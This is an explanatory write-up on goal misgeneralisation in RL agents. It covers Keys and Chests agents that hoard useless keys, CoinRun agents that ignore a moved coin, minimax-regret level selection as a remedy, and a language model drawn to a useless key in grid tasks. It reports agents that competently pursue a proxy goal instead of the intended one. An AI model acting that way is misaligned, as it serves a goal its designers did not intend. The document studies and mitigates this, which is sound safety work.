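The agent routinely made detours to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, although the extra keys couldn't increase its total reward and fetching them delayed the chests. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory, in the corner of the screen. Its average return was much lower than on the training levels. Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure *goal misgeneralisation*, in which an agent in an unfamiliar setting still acts capably but appears to optimise a different reward from the one its designers intended.

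"Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" suggests that the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible while sometimes visiting chests, partly because keys are a less sparse signal. Keys were rarer than chests in training, but the agent needs a key for each chest, so it can never open more chests than it has collected keys.

The agent never received a reward for picking up a key, so it probably learned to seek keys through its value function. In training, the agent usually opened a chest soon after picking up a key. The value function would therefore learn to predict more reward whenever the agent picked one up, and PPO would reinforce the moves that led to keys. To learn that a key can be useless, the agent would have had to compare the keys it held with the chests that were left, and the training levels never required this. Discounting discouraged detours only slightly,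 since with γ at 0.999, a 50-step detour reduces the value of a later chest by about 5%.

### Is "collect keys" really a goal?

Langosco and colleagues' definition requires only that the agent appear to optimise a different reward. They acknowledge that several rewards can fit the same behaviour, but consider it enough to show that one plausible alternative exists.

The agent may also have no goal in any richer sense. A rule such as "move towards the nearest key and open any chest on the way" would produce most of this behaviour, much like the chain of responses that solves DoorKey. The agent also pursued keys in its inventory, which fits such a rule better than a goal of owning keys, since it already had them. Langosco and colleagues say their experiments don't show that an agent searches internally for ways to reach a goal.

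An agent's policy and value function can even reflect different goals. In another of their experiments, on the platform game CoinRun, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the training levels, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent generally ran past it to the end. When they then made the wall passable, the agent went through it all 114 times it got there, although its value function gave the highest value to the spot just before the wall. The policy had apparently learned "move right" and the value function "be at the wall". The researchers didn't run a comparable test on Keys and Chests.

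One formal test of whether behaviour is goal-directed compares two explanations of the agent's path. The first is a mixture of agents that each seek some reward, and the second is a mixture of "devices" that follow a fixed rule from observation to action. If the path is more probable under the first explanation, the behaviour counts as goal-directed. Researchers tried the test on artificial paths in a 20×20 grid. Paths that led efficiently to the goal's old position had a 99.99% probability of being goal-directed, compared with 7% for paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route.

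But these devices could observe only the type of square directly ahead. A rule such as "move towards the nearest key" needs a wider view, so it wasn't among the alternatives. The test can therefore classify an agent as goal-directed even if a fairly simple rule explains everything it does.

A better argument for using the word "goal" is that it can predict behaviour in new situations. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze. Most of the agents then trained on a second object. The researchers placed each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They gave every object a score and modelled the choice as

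probability of choosing A over B = σ(score of A − score of B)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs. Nothing in training required the agents to be this consistent.

Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second. An agent that first earns bonuses for picking up keys might therefore keep seeking keys after the bonuses stop. Brown and Young's mazes don't test this, because they had no subgoals. Consistent choices also don't show what happens inside the agent, since a network that responds more strongly to some shapes and colours would make the same choices.

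### Choosing levels by regret

If the training levels never show that keys can be useless, the obvious remedy is to add levels that do. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, studied what happens when such levels are rare. Their method relies on *regret*, the difference between the best possible return on a level and the return the agent gets:

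regret of policy π on level θ = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here V is the expected return, and the maximum is over all policies π′. If the best policy has an expected return of 3 on a level and the agent has 1, the agent's regret is 2.

Ordinary training maximises the average return. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and keys are useless in 1% of levels. An agent that fails completely on those levels loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that gets within 0.01 of the best average could still produce this agent. *Minimax regret* training instead minimises the policy's largest regret. An adversary keeps choosing levels on which the agent has high regret, and these should include the levels where collecting every key is a mistake.

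Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that minimizing the largest regret works in the ideal case. If the agent sees the whole level, some policy has zero regret on every level. A policy whose largest regret is within ε of the minimum therefore has regret of at most ε on every level, however rare that level was in training. The guarantee is weaker when the agent has only a partial view, as in standard DoorKey, because there may be no policy with zero regret on every level.

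In one version of Keys and Chests, the agent moves through a 13×13 maze and earns 1 point per chest. Ordinary levels have 3 keys and 10 chests. An agent that overvalues keys still does fairly well on these because it needs every key. Other levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so at least seven keys are useless and an agent that collects them can waste time. These levels don't always expose the problem, because picking up a useless key takes no extra time if it lies on the way to a chest.

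The researchers varied the share of 10-key levels in training and then tested the agents on 10-key levels alone. Agents trained with ordinary random sampling kept collecting more keys than they needed unless 10-key levels made up at least about 10% of training. Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced a similar problem in CoinRun by moving the coin in 2% of training levels.

Low scores on 10-key levels could also have come from incompetence, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues checked how many keys the agents carried. The low-scoring agents still appeared competent at collecting keys.

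### Where the method worked and failed

The regret-based methods, ACCEL and a version of Prioritized Level Replay, both need an estimate of the best possible return on each level. In one set of experiments, the researchers calculated that return exactly by comparing 21,600 possible orders for collecting three keys and three chests. With exact regret, ACCEL largely prevented the problem even when only one training level in 100,000 had 10 keys.

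An exact calculation is impractical for most tasks, so the researchers also tried an estimate that needs no knowledge of the game. It subtracts the agent's latest average return on a level from the highest return the agent has ever achieved there. With this estimate, ACCEL did worse than random sampling on Keys and Chests, and the adversary failed to favour the 10-key levels.

The estimate is too low when the agent has never done well on a level. Suppose it could open three chests but usually opens one and has never opened more. Ignoring discounting, its regret is about 2, but the estimate is about 0. This error is likely on the 10-key levels because chests are so rare there that the agent seldom opens several by chance.

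The adversary also needs access to the right levels. In the main experiments, ACCEL could move keys and chests but not change how many there were. When the researchers let it switch between levels with few keys and levels with few chests, it found many 10-key levels even if the original training set had none. But someone still had to realise that the ratio of keys to chests might matter.

Training only on the revealing levels isn't a solution either. Agents that saw nothing but 10-key levels did poorly on the ordinary ones.

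### A language model and a useless key

A language model could be drawn to keys because of what it has read about them, even if it has never received a reward in the maze. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests this with GPT-OSS-20B, which solved every grid in which it needed the key. The researchers also removed the door from some grids. In others, they put a useless key on one of two equally short paths. The model saw the whole grid as text and picked up the key automatically when it stepped on the key's square.

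| Grid | Reached the goal | Optimal moves | Took the key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| key needed for the door | 100% | 98.7% | 100% |
| key but no door | 98.9% | 97.2% | 17% |
| two paths, useless key on one | 71.4% | 76.0% | 67.3% |
| the same two paths, no key | 75.5% | 74.3% | – |

In the grids without a door, 75% of the model's non-optimal moves went towards the key, but only about 3% of its moves were non-optimal. In an open grid, about half of all possible moves bring the agent closer to any given square anyway. Some of the pick-ups may also have been accidental, since the model only had to walk over the key to pick it up.

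The grids with two paths give stronger evidence, but the researchers don't report how often the model chose the same path when there was no key on it. If the model would otherwise have chosen each path half the time, then choosing the path with the key in 67.3% of about 100 runs is unlikely to be chance. The researchers also conclude that the key lowered the success rate, but a gap of about four runs in 100 could easily be chance.

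The researchers suggest that the model has learned from text to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association competes with the instruction to take the shortest route. There are at least three other possibilities:

- The prompt told the model to get the key before trying to open the door, even in grids with no door. The model may have taken this as a hint.
- The key cost nothing on one of two equally short paths. If the model had any doubt about whether a door blocked its way, taking the key was sensible, and the key was still only a means.
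- The model ran at low reasoning effort, because at higher settings it didn't finish reasoning on large or dense grids. It may not have checked whether the key was useful.

Simple changes to the prompt could help separate these explanations. If calling the key a "token" with no known use made the model stop pursuing it, associations with the word "key" would be the likely cause. If telling the model that the grid had no doors made it stop, uncertainty about the route would be more likely.

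### What the model's internal activity adds

The probe that decoded a rough map from the model's internal activity identified about 70% of squares correctly. Even on 15×15 grids, its estimates of the agent's and goal's positions were less than two squares off on average, but it often missed walls.

The researchers then checked whether the model's wrong moves would have been right on this blurry decoded map. On average, 58% of them were, which suggests that the model was often heading for the goal with a faulty map. But most of the moves that were wrong on the decoded map were right on the real grid, so the probe evidently missed information that the model had.

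The probe for the model's next ten moves predicted the first move correctly 42% of the time before the model wrote out its reasoning and 66% afterwards. Before the reasoning, it predicted all of the first five correctly 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The model's activity therefore contains some information about a route, but the probe can't reliably read a detailed plan from it.

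To test whether the model used this kind of information, the researchers copied in activity from runs in which the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Copying a single layer never changed the model's move in 456 attempts, while copying all the layers at once always did. So the researchers could read the information in one layer but couldn't change the model's move by replacing that layer alone.

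None of this explains why the model tends to head for the key, because the probes were for grids without keys. A more direct study would train a probe to identify the square the model is heading for, then check whether the probe picks out the key's square when there is no door.

### Levels that separate the key from the goal

Designers can make the difference visible by adding test levels in which the usual subgoal is useless, already met or too costly. For DoorKey, these could be:

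| Key | Test level | Best behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| useless | the door is already open | walk past the key to the goal |
| already held | the agent starts with the key, and a second key lies on the floor | go straight to the door |
| too costly | the key is far away, and a shorter route avoids the locked door | take the route without the door |

As with any changed rule, the agent should have a chance to learn what these levels require during training, for example by walking through open doors. Each level also needs two comparison versions, one with no key and one with an unrelated object, such as a ball, in the key's place. These show whether the agent is drawn to keys in particular, to any object, or to that part of the room.

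Success rates would mostly fail to reveal the problem, because an agent that fetches a useless key can still reach the goal. MiniGrid's reward also changes little, since a ten-step detour on the 8×8 grid lowers it by only 0.9 × 10/640, or about 0.014. Researchers should instead count unnecessary pick-ups and extra steps. MiniGrid suits this well because the agent has to choose "pick up" to collect a key and can't do so just by walking over it.

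Moving the useless key further away would show how strongly the agent is drawn to it. With γ at 0.99, a ten-step detour reduces the discounted value of reaching the goal by about 10%. An agent that regularly makes this detour acts as if the key were worth roughly a tenth of the goal. An agent that ignores any key more than two steps out of its way acts as if the key were worth only about 2% of the goal.
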